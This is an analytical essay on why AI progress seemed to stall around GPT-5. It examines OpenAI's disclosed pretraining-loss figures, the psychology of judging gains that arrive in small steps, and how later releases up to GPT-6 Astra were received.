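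Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

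Even the slow rate overstates progress after GPT-4. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.07 over the roughly three years the first line covers. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, so OpenAI had made nearly all of that gain by March 2023, and most of the base models it released over the next three years added very little.

### Base models that don't match their names

Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's data, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict the test data about equally well, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, although they were released 14 months apart and differ by a full version number. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz calls the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

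Pretraining hardly changed at GPT-5, but the base model clearly improved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Someone who took version numbers as a guide to pretraining would have expected the biggest change at GPT-5 and little between the two later releases.

The two pairs also give a rough idea of how much work other than pretraining contributed. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, although pretraining had hardly changed. GPT-4.5 set no record on that index, so it scored below o1's 142.7. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, at least 16 points more than GPT-4.5, although their base models predict text about equally well. Post-training and reasoning probably account for most of the difference, though the two base models may differ in ways that a test on code does not capture.

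"Reasoning" is itself a label for several changes. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months developers put more reinforcement learning into post-training, let models use more compute on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Because of this timing, researchers can't separate the changes' effects in the capability record.

### The pause and the plateau narrative

Newport was right that one kind of progress had stalled, since OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with one expensive exception. But he was wrong to treat other methods as a source of only minor improvements, because they probably produced most of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.

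The exception, GPT-4.5, weakens the claim that bigger models had stopped getting better at prediction. It was larger than GPT-4 and predicted the test data better, which is the kind of improvement scaling laws describe. People found it disappointing because better prediction, without reasoning training, did not make it much better at hard problems. OpenAI later added reasoning training to another base model of similar quality and marketed the result as a new class of intelligence.

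The data are also evidence against attributing the plateau narrative to packaging alone. Confusing names and frequent releases help explain why so many people overlooked what o1 and o3 could do, but not why OpenAI had no far better base model to offer in August 2025. People who expected "GPT-5" to mean a new base model, as far above GPT-4's as GPT-4's was above its predecessor, were correct to conclude that no such model had arrived.

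Despite the equal log-perplexity, OpenAI may have advanced its pretraining by fitting GPT-4's quality of prediction into a much smaller model. That would help explain why processing a million tokens cost about a tenth as much with GPT-5 as with GPT-4. It would also have made long chains of reasoning affordable. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, and cheaper chips or thinner profit margins could explain part of the price cut. But it fits the industry's preference for small models in 2024.

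### Could the flat years be an artefact?

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The correction matters because log-perplexity is an average per token, and if a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict.

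If the old tokenizer splits a passage of code into 250 tokens and a model's average error is 0.91 per token, its total error is 227.5. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 230 tokens and the total error stays the same, the average rises to 0.99. This 8% reduction in tokens would cancel out an improvement in average error as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

An uncorrected tokenizer switch could thus have made the period after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Correcting for the switch also shouldn't change the similarity between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, since both came after it.

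Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small dataset is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring a single model, because all the models are tested on the same easy and hard passages. A single company's code may still differ from other text, or even from other code.

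Ord has also objected that OpenAI tests its models only on code, which developers now emphasise more in training than before, so better scores could reflect specialisation. This is a fair reason to distrust the exact size of the fall in 2026, but a weaker reason to dismiss the flat years. If OpenAI was already putting more emphasis on code between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the scores should have improved then too.

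Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the code objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the log-perplexity of their base models, correcting for different tokenizers, on three collections of text newer than the models' training data. One contained web pages, one contained code and one was miscellaneous. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which one he used.

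That is only partly reassuring. Each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, and scores on the individual datasets did not always agree as closely, whereas OpenAI's figures come from one dataset. A study of other companies' models also cannot show whether OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026 in a way that happened to suit its own codebase.

### How much progress the measure misses

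According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. This is the most important gap in pretraining loss as a measure of progress.

Ivanov's main result puts a number on this. He fitted the equation

ECI = *a* + *bL* + *ct*,

where *L* is the base model's log-perplexity and *t* is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient *c* then says how fast scores rise among models whose base models are equally good. It came to 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace did not depend on lower perplexity.

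OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5 implies a somewhat higher rate, about 10 points a year with almost no change in log-perplexity. The higher rate is plausible because the period includes the introduction of reasoning models, while every model in Ivanov's sample could already reason. He warns that his estimate may not apply to closed models. Still, both figures suggest that AI can keep improving during a pause in pretraining.

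Another weakness of the scale is that nobody knows its lowest possible value. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. The improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects gains near the floor to look smaller but mean more, so a flattening curve in future would not be clear evidence of a slowdown.

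### Why pretraining sped up in 2026

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary account, in which OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which gw calls common knowledge. A model known internally as Spud followed around March 2026, and Greg Brockman described it as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up, with far more computing power than its last successful runs had used. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the GPT-6.2 generation. Outsiders usually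 estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time for further, possibly overlapping, increases in scale.

gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

The "seven times faster" figure compares 2026 with an unusually slow period, most of which followed GPT-4, so the faster pace is compatible with catching up. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the disclosure in November 2026, log-perplexity fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. Steady progress could have produced the same result without any acceleration. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also fast, at 0.28 a year if GPT-3.5 dates from the launch of ChatGPT, or 0.06 if it dates from a year before that. The 2026 rate of 0.156 a year lies between the two.

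If gw is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If AI is now speeding up the research, the fall should continue or get steeper. Mowshowitz sees another gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model, so there is no sign of slowing yet. Cotra and colleagues left that model out of their fit. One unreleased model isn't enough evidence to decide between the two accounts, which could both be partly true.

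Mowshowitz takes the disclosure as further evidence that AI capabilities are accelerating. So far the ECI gives limited support for that. Since August 2025 the best score has risen only slightly faster than over the whole period since late 2024, and the two rates come from different versions of the index. Even if the difference is real, it is far smaller than the sevenfold increase in the pace of pretraining improvement. The benefit may come later, since post-training takes time and developers don't release their best models immediately.

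### Speed-ups at different times in different laboratories

OpenAI's capabilities accelerated about a year and a half before its pretraining did. The ECI record began to rise faster in the second half of 2024, while log-perplexity was flat. Log-perplexity began to fall quickly only in 2026. The timing differed at other developers.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, separates the ECI frontier by developer. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and which then overtook its rivals. Anthropic's rate did not increase that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, it then caught up and took the lead. Each company's rate doubled only once, so the frontier's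 rate did not double twice.

People have explained the second speed-up differently from the first. METR spent months investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. As Mowshowitz summarizes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

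nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't simply be large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic later than it reached OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time weren't good enough. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, so its conclusion deserves more weight, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind it. The public data on their own are too sparse and noisy to rule out the simpler explanation.

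Release decisions also affect this evidence. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration is visible only when the company's unreleased models are included.

None of this establishes whether Anthropic or Google had a pause in pretraining like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz has called on both to publish their own perplexity scores, even if outsiders could at first compare scores only between models from the same company. Nathan Calvin, a commentator he quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's Anthropic report already contains such figures.

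## How people judge improvement that arrives in pieces

The small-steps view depends on the assumption that people are less impressed by a gain when it arrives in instalments. A well-known theory of consumer behaviour predicts the opposite, although the assumption sounds like common sense. If the assumption is wrong, the releases before August 2025 should together have impressed people at least as much as a single giant GPT-5 release would have.

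### Why two gains can please more than one

Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, advised sellers to present gains separately. He started from prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point rather than their total wealth. Each further unit of gain adds less value than the one before, so the difference between $10 and $20 seems greater than the difference between $110 and $120. If *v* is the value of a gain, then for any two gains *x* and *y*

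*v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) > *v*(*x* + *y*).

Thaler's moral was "don't wrap all the Christmas presents in one box."

Suppose the satisfaction users get from an improvement of size *x* is *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88, with the exponent chosen for illustration. A gain of 10 is then worth 7.6, so ten separate gains of 10 are worth 76, while a single gain of 100 is worth only 58. Under this assumption, a developer that splits one large improvement into ten equal releases gives its users about a third more satisfaction.

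Thaler tested the idea on 87 statistics students at Cornell University. He described a Mr. A, who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another, and a Mr. B, who won $75 in a single lottery. Of the students, 56 thought A was happier, 16 chose B and 15 saw no difference.

This small test asked students which of two imaginary men was happier. The small-steps view is about how large a gain people perceive, which the students did not have to judge because they could see that both men had won $75. People who use AI models never see such a total. They might enjoy ten updates in a row and still believe that little has changed overall, so Thaler could be right about satisfaction and the small-steps view right about perceived gains.

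Thaler's theory also covers outcomes that mix good and bad. When Mr. A won $100 but had to pay $80 for a damaged rug, and Mr. B won $20, 61 students thought B was happier. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, so people feel better if they subtract a small loss from a larger gain and consider only the net gain. Thaler warns that this works only for things of the same kind, since winning $100 "does not cancel a toothache". No gain in capability from GPT-5 could make up for the loss of GPT-4o's warmth for people who had used it for company.

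### Steps too small to notice

Thaler's sum counts every gain, however small. The table shows what happens to the example if some gains go unnoticed.

| Assumption | Ten gains of 10 | One gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People notice every gain in full | 76 | 58 |
| People miss the first 5 units of every gain | 41 | 55 |
| People miss gains below 12, and their baseline moves up anyway | 0 | 58 |
| People miss gains below 12, and their baseline stays put until they notice a change | 70 | 58 |

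A little inattention reverses the result. With this exponent, the single large gain has the higher perceived value once people miss about the first 3 units of every step.

The last two rows differ only in what happens to the baseline. If people miss an improvement and keep comparing new models with the old one, the missed gains add up. After two steps, the new model is 20 units above the baseline, which is enough to notice, and over ten steps people get five pleasant surprises worth 70 in total. The small-steps view therefore holds only if people get used to improvements they never noticed.

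Even attentive users can miss a small step because the quality of an AI model's answers varies. Suppose a user gets good answers to 80% of their questions and a new model raises this to 98%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test (at the 5% significance level), the user would need to ask each model about 47 questions. If the same improvement came in six steps of three percentage points, detecting the first step would take about 2,600 questions per model, and detecting the last would take about 590. Someone who asks 50 questions a week would need a year to detect the first step, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

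*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Some participants went through items one at a time and stopped when they had formed an opinion. Others saw a sample and predicted how many items they would need. The first group stopped sooner than the second group predicted. A user who forms an opinion of a new model after a handful of questions can easily miss a real improvement, or see one that isn't there. This made the broken router on GPT-5's launch day more damaging, since many people would have made up their minds before OpenAI repaired it.

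### How fast a baseline moves

The best measurement of a moving baseline comes from a study of tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about the weather in each county each week, compared the temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year, and checked whether similar departures from that average had occurred there in recent years.

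People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. After about five consecutive years of unusual cold, people in a county no longer tweeted about it more than normal. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people more negative, and the effect did not fade even after five to ten years, though people had stopped remarking on the weather. If the same is true of AI, a lack of excitement about new models is poor evidence that the models have stopped affecting people's lives.

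A moving baseline can make steady change look like almost no change. If something improves at a constant rate and people compare it with how it was some time ago, then

perceived gain = rate of improvement × age of the baseline.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the best ECI score rose by about 10 points a year. Someone who compared each new model with the best one from two months earlier would have seen a gain of less than 2 points every time, but comparing GPT-5 directly with GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, would have shown a gain of 24 points. Release frequency matters because each new release can become the baseline for judging the next. If progress becomes twice as fast and releases come twice as often, someone who always compares a new model with the last one will see the same gain per release and perceive no acceleration.

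Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in climate projections. Under a high-emissions scenario, temperatures rise far above those of 1981–2010 during this century. But they stay only slightly above the moving baseline, and they fall below it in 26% of years.

But the weather baseline moves slowly, which is a problem for the small-steps view. In August 2025, a baseline two to eight years old would have consisted of models from before August 2023, the best of which was GPT-4. People who judged AI as they judge the weather would have seen nearly the whole gain. The small-steps view works only if the baseline for AI moves in weeks or months. That is plausible, since many people use a chatbot daily while the last week of March comes once a year, but the weather study does not show it.

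Expectations can also shift people's baseline before a release. Thaler assumes that an outcome people fully expect is worth nothing to them when it arrives, as when someone opens a pay envelope and finds the usual amount. Regular releases may lead people to expect steady improvement. A model that matched the trend would then not impress them, and one that fell slightly short would count as a loss, much as in the expectation-disconfirmation theory discussed earlier. A rare leap is harder to anticipate, so more of it comes as a surprise.

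### Pass marks

A name can also change how people judge steps by setting a threshold. The closest experiments are the 14 in psychologist Ed O'Brien's *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* (2022), which had 10,556 participants in total.

In the first, 401 people read about pairs that were trying to improve, such as two manufacturers that wanted to do less harm to the environment. Both started at the same point, and a year later each had a score for its improvement. Participants could call either one superior or say they saw no difference. Some also learned that a score below a cutoff, somewhere between 41 and 60, counted as a fail.

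| Scores of the pair | Chose the better one, no cutoff | Chose the better one, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both low (1–20 and 21–40) | 85% | 55% |
| Both high (61–80 and 81–100) | 82% | 76% |

The cutoff made many people treat two failures as equal, even though one had improved about 20 points more than the other. It had no clear effect on how they judged two successes.

O'Brien's second experiment is even closer to the argument about names, because he kept the scores the same and moved only the cutoff. With no cutoff, 78% of people chose the better option, compared with 75% when both options passed and only 60% when both failed. OpenAI's promises for GPT-5 may have worked the same way. If the pass mark was a leap like the one to GPT-4, then o3, GPT-5 and their rivals had all failed, and the differences between them no longer seemed to matter. John Licato treated the name as a pass mark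 when he said GPT-5 was really "GPT-4.2".

Two things limit the comparison. First, even with a cutoff, more than half of participants recognized the better of two failures. Second, O'Brien attributes the effect to moral judgement, because people took falling short as a sign that someone was not seriously trying to change. People don't normally judge software this way, although they may judge the company that makes it. The popular Reddit complaint that OpenAI cared more about costs than about new capabilities was a judgement of this kind.

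People also seem to give extra weight to a change that crosses the line between bad and good. *Perceiving Attitude Change*, a set of experiments with 2,880 participants, found that a shift in someone's opinion from negative to positive looked larger than an equal shift that stayed on one side. Lovely makes a similar point about AI in Obsolete. GPT-3's successors crossed that line when they learned to follow instructions. Lovely thinks models cross it less often as they improve, because they have fewer new abilities left to gain. If so, GPT-5 would have felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4 even if it had improved by the same amount and OpenAI had released nothing in between.

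### Thermometers and frozen lakes

Gradual change can seem larger when people see it as a series of either-or outcomes. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people the winter history of an invented town from 1939 to 2019. Some saw a graph of average temperatures, and others saw a graph of whether the local lake had frozen each year. Each temperature graph was paired with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend. People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures.

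In a second experiment, with 398 people, neither dataset contained a sudden shift, but 73% of those who saw the lake data and 56% of those who saw temperatures thought there had been one. People who believed they had seen a shift also rated the impact higher.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the illusion with a statistical model that looks for the year in which a pattern changed. For each year *i*, it calculates

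P(change at *i* | data) ∝ P(data | change at *i*) × P(change at *i*),

where the last term is how likely a change in that year seemed beforehand. The model assumes one constant pattern before the change and another after it. When temperatures drift upwards, the model can attribute much of the drift to ordinary variation from year to year. A series of yes-or-no events gives it less room to do that, so a run of winters without ice looks like a change in how often the lake freezes. Even an ideal reasoner could fall for the illusion, if it considered only sudden changes.

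AI progress is reported both as continuous scores and as yes-or-no results. An index score is continuous, like a temperature reading, while passing a bar exam is yes-or-no, like whether a lake froze. Much of what people remember about GPT-4 was yes-or-no, whereas GPT-5's gains were mostly percentages. People may also treat a whole-number version name as a yes-or-no result. For 29 months after GPT-4 there was no GPT-5, even though the models kept improving. That could make progress look absent for two years and then make people expect all of it at once. Liu and colleagues did not test product names, so this is speculation.

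Records are also yes-or-no events. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses 1,605 survey responses in which Americans compared the heat of 2022 with earlier years. With the weather held constant, each additional record-hot day raised the answer by 0.008 on a five-point scale, so ten would raise it by 0.08. The effect is tiny, but it would make many small steps seem like more change than one large step. Ten models set a record on the ECI after GPT-4, up to and including GPT-5, while a single leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have set only one.

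### Bad signs and mixed news

People also need less evidence to believe in a decline than in an improvement. Jacobs's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes ten studies that O'Brien and Nadav Klein published in 2017. In one, 239 people read eight scenarios and chose how many signs they would need before they believed in a lasting change. For example, they said how many poor performances would put a good athlete in "official decline", and how many good performances would show that a poor athlete was officially improving. In every scenario, they needed fewer signs for decline than for improvement.

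In another of these studies, 500 people saw the same ambiguous graph of the American economy. Half were told it showed improvement and half that it showed decline. Those told it showed decline were more likely to see a real trend instead of noise. Jacobs doesn't give the size of either effect. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* summarizes a related study that found the same asymmetry in judgements of people's moral character.

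This research doesn't directly support the small-steps view. If people count signs of improvement, ten small releases would give them ten signs instead of the one they'd get from a single big release. But the research helps explain why GPT-5's first week did so much damage. Anyone can check whether a model has miscounted the letters in "blueberry", and people need few such signs to conclude that something has gotten worse.

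Without any signs, people seem to lean the other way. *The Improvement Default* reports an experiment in which about 400 participants rated recent change on a scale where 4 meant no change.

| What participants learned | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Only good news | 5.57 |
| Nothing | 4.93 |
| A mixture of good and bad news | 3.57 |
| Only bad news | 2.84 |

In the experiment, people who knew nothing assumed that things were getting better, but a mixture of good and bad news made them assume decline. Closely spaced releases tend to produce this kind of mixture, because a model only slightly ahead of its rivals wins some comparisons and loses others. GPT-5 set a record on FrontierMath but lost to Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, whereas GPT-4 was far enough ahead in 2023 to win almost every comparison. Small steps could therefore create an impression of decline even among people who notice every gain. This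 mechanism may fit GPT-5's reviews better than the others in this research, though nobody in the experiment was judging an AI model.

### Gains that ordinary users could not see

A rival view holds that how often models were released hardly mattered, because most people couldn't have noticed the improvement at any pace. Peter Wildeford argued at GPT-5's launch that models had become better than a typical user's requests require. He said the people who vote on anonymous answers in Chatbot Arena could no longer tell a good model from a great one, and compared them to drinkers who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

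Wildeford is talking about everyday questions that older models already answered well, which differs from Lovely's point about advances that outsiders can't judge. A commenter on Lovely's article took Lovely's point further and asked how anyone could tell if a model were smarter than they were. The same commenter had found GPT-5 very helpful with medical and mathematical problems, so having hard questions to ask probably matters more than being able to grade the answers.

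The earlier calculation shows how strong Wildeford's point could be. If someone already gets good answers 95% of the time and several releases together raise that to 98%, they would need about 590 questions per model to detect the improvement. Combining those releases into one would not help, because the total gain is so small. A programmer whose success rate on difficult tasks rises from 20% to 60% could detect the change after about 23 tasks with each model.

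How readily people notice a change may also depend on its consequences for them. O'Brien (2024) proposes that the more people think they would have to adapt to a change, the less of it they need to see before they notice it. If so, a programmer who fears for their job should notice a smaller improvement than someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes. O'Brien developed this theory for change in general, without reference to AI models.

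It also matters which models people had used. Wildeford estimated that 12 to 14 million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid for it, so about 98% used it for free. People who had never tried o1 or o3 could not have got used to them, so those intermediate releases did not hide any progress from them. If GPT-5 gave these people a reasoning model, they got the past year's gains all at once and should have been impressed, according to the small-steps view. If it didn't, as Wildeford suspected was the case for the free version, they had no large gain to notice.

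This is a serious problem for the small-steps view as an explanation of how ordinary users judge progress, although paying for ChatGPT only roughly indicates who had used a reasoning model. People can also get used to a model by reading about it. A free user who saw the headlines about o3 in December 2024 might have found GPT-5 unsurprising without having tried either model.

Wildeford expected free users to notice GPT-5 more for its convenience than its intelligence. He called it "a giant leap for normal people" because it was faster, made fewer things up and no longer made them choose between "4o" and "o4". The petition to bring back GPT-4o suggests that he was right about what users notice but too hopeful about how they would respond. Thousands of people could immediately tell the two models apart by their manner.

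The small-steps view fits the people who wrote about GPT-5 better. Journalists, forecasters and professional testers had tried the intermediate models, knew the latest scores and had reason to compare GPT-5 with a rival model released the month before. They were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but the plateau narrative came largely from them.

A blind comparison could distinguish between the two views. People would ask their own questions and see answers from GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 without knowing which model wrote each one. If small steps hid a large gain, people should strongly prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4 but have only weak preferences between consecutive models. If the gain was invisible to ordinary users, they should have trouble telling even GPT-4 from GPT-5, while programmers and mathematicians should find it easy. Testing the effect of spacing out releases would take longer, because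 one group would receive the models one after another over several months while another went straight from the first to the last.

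## How later releases, up to GPT-6, were received

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. In between, its version numbers went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, and Anthropic and Google kept releasing models too. Like GPT-5, GPT-6 was a whole-number release that followed many intermediate ones, so its reception can serve as a test of the three explanations for GPT-5's reception.

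### What each view predicts

If small releases make large gains harder to notice, GPT-6 should have disappointed people at least as much as GPT-5 did, because releases had sped up and reviewers had an even more recent model to compare it with.

The prediction from the naming explanation is less clear, because it depends on what people expected of a model called GPT-6. They should have been disappointed again if they still expected a whole-number release to bring another advance like GPT-4, and easier to please if GPT-5 had lowered their expectations.

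If the slowdown was real, people disliked GPT-5 because it lacked a better base model. Opinion should then have recovered in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining improved again. Sceptics who thought the slowdown would last had reason to expect another weak release.

### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Spud

Opinion had begun to shift months before GPT-6. In April 2026 Lee wrote that METR's chart, especially the score of Claude Opus 4.6, had done a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. So a model with a modest version number could change how people saw the field.

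The jump may have been smaller than it looked. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR had few tasks left that could measure the upper limit of the model's ability. The confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April under a new name, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it. When METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, Gary Marcus argued against what he called a "misplaced panic". Few people could test the model themselves or post screenshots of simple mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "blueberry", so most opinions of it came from charts and reports. Restricted access may therefore help a model's reputation, though Opus 4.6 made its impression without it.

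Some observers expected OpenAI's next big model, code-named Spud, to be GPT-6, but OpenAI very probably released it as GPT-5.5. Greg Brockman described both Spud and GPT-5.5 as the product of two years of research, and GPT-5.5 came out in April, about a month after the date usually given for Spud. GPT-5.5 scored 8.7 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, which would have been the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 if OpenAI had called this model GPT-6. OpenAI saved that name for Astra, which roughly doubled the gain between the two whole-number releases.

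The table compares five releases. The interval runs from the developer's previous main release, which the third column names.

| Release | Type of name | Interval | Frontier step | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Whole number | Under 4 months (o3) | 1.3 to 2.5 ECI points | Disappointment and talk of a plateau |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New name | About 2 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | Horizon up from about 12 hours to at least 16 | Alarm |
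| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Half step | Under 3 months (GPT-5.4) | Unknown | "New class of intelligence", according to OpenAI; otherwise unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Whole number | About 2 months (GPT-5.6 Sol) | About 2 ECI points | Mostly impressed; dispute over AGI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Whole number with a new tier name | About 10 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | Unknown | Unclear; Google restricted access at first |

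The interval for GPT-6 comes from Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI uvedla GPT-6 Astra a mluví o obecné umělé inteligenci*. Gemini 4 could have been a third whole-number case, but Google released it in pieces, so people had no single day on which to judge it as they had judged GPT-5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models released between 10 and 18 November and calls the new names potentially confusing.

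### A step of the same size and a warmer welcome

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI, about 2 points above the best earlier model. GPT-5 had scored 150, also about 2 points above the previous best. In both cases, nearly nine-tenths of the gain since the previous whole-numbered GPT release had already appeared in other public models, and the final step was small enough to be noise.

GPT-6 was 17 points above GPT-5, a smaller gain than GPT-5's 24 points over GPT-4, but OpenAI made it in less than half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is about 11 times GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was 61-fold on the tasks METR introduced in January 2026. METR has changed its tasks since then, so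 the 11-fold figure is rough, but it implies a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports.

OpenAI also promised at least as much as it had for GPT-5. Asianet Newsable reports that Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and suggested that people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this model. He was more careful in remarks published by the Hindustan Times, saying that many improvements remained and leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. OpenAI did not formally claim to have achieved AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

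GPT-6 was received better than GPT-5, although a similar step and a grander promise should have made its reception at least as bad. Marcus is the clearest case, because he judged both models within days of their release. He dismissed GPT-5, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the new model "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested a genuine advance. The table adds three tests on which people judged both models.

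| | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | "Overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" | "Pretty impressive" |
| Artificial Analysis's index | First place | Slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| ARC-AGI puzzles | Behind Grok 4 | Record, on a newer version |
| FrontierMath | Record, roughly on trend | 98% on the hardest tier |

The second row suggests that a model's lead over its rivals does not decide its reception. People called GPT-5 a failure even though it topped that index. GPT-6 impressed people without topping it, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in one of the less enthusiastic reports, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The report also noted that Astra cost 50% more to run on the index's tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though less than Fable 5.1.

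Other early reviews were mostly positive. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* called the model a major upgrade for businesses. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post for the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto wrote that the model's one big problem was being too good, because it would need a miracle to meet the expectations its results on paper had set for the real world. He thought people might be getting used to astonishing demonstrations, but added that no one denied the models were incredible, "Not even Gary Marcus!" In the year to September 2026, the argument had shifted from whether AI had hit a wall to whether Astra deserved to be called AGI.

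A strict version of the small-steps view is therefore wrong, because a whole-number release can still impress people when it follows many closely spaced intermediate releases and barely raises the top score on a broad index.

But an average can hide large gains on the tests people talk about. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which remove that memory. People who followed this test saw a much larger jump in September than the 2-point rise on the ECI suggests. The test's makers did not consider even the higher score proof of AGI, because the games are closed and bound by rules.

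The size of the improvement still depended on the baseline. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares this with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of about 7 points. TechRadar also reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, which is only 2.4 points below Astra. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can identify where to click, Astra led Sol by almost 16 points but Claude Fable 5 by only about 5. OpenAI's customers may have noticed a bigger change than people who already used Claude.

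### How the two launches differed

GPT-5 reached all of ChatGPT's users at once, with a broken router. Astra went first to approved organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and then to paying subscribers, but people on the Free and Go plans could not use it. The first opinions of Astra so came from a much narrower group, which excluded many of the people who would have tested it by asking it to count letters. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had received an early look at Astra while sceptics had not. He expected the initial enthusiasm to fade, as it often had before.

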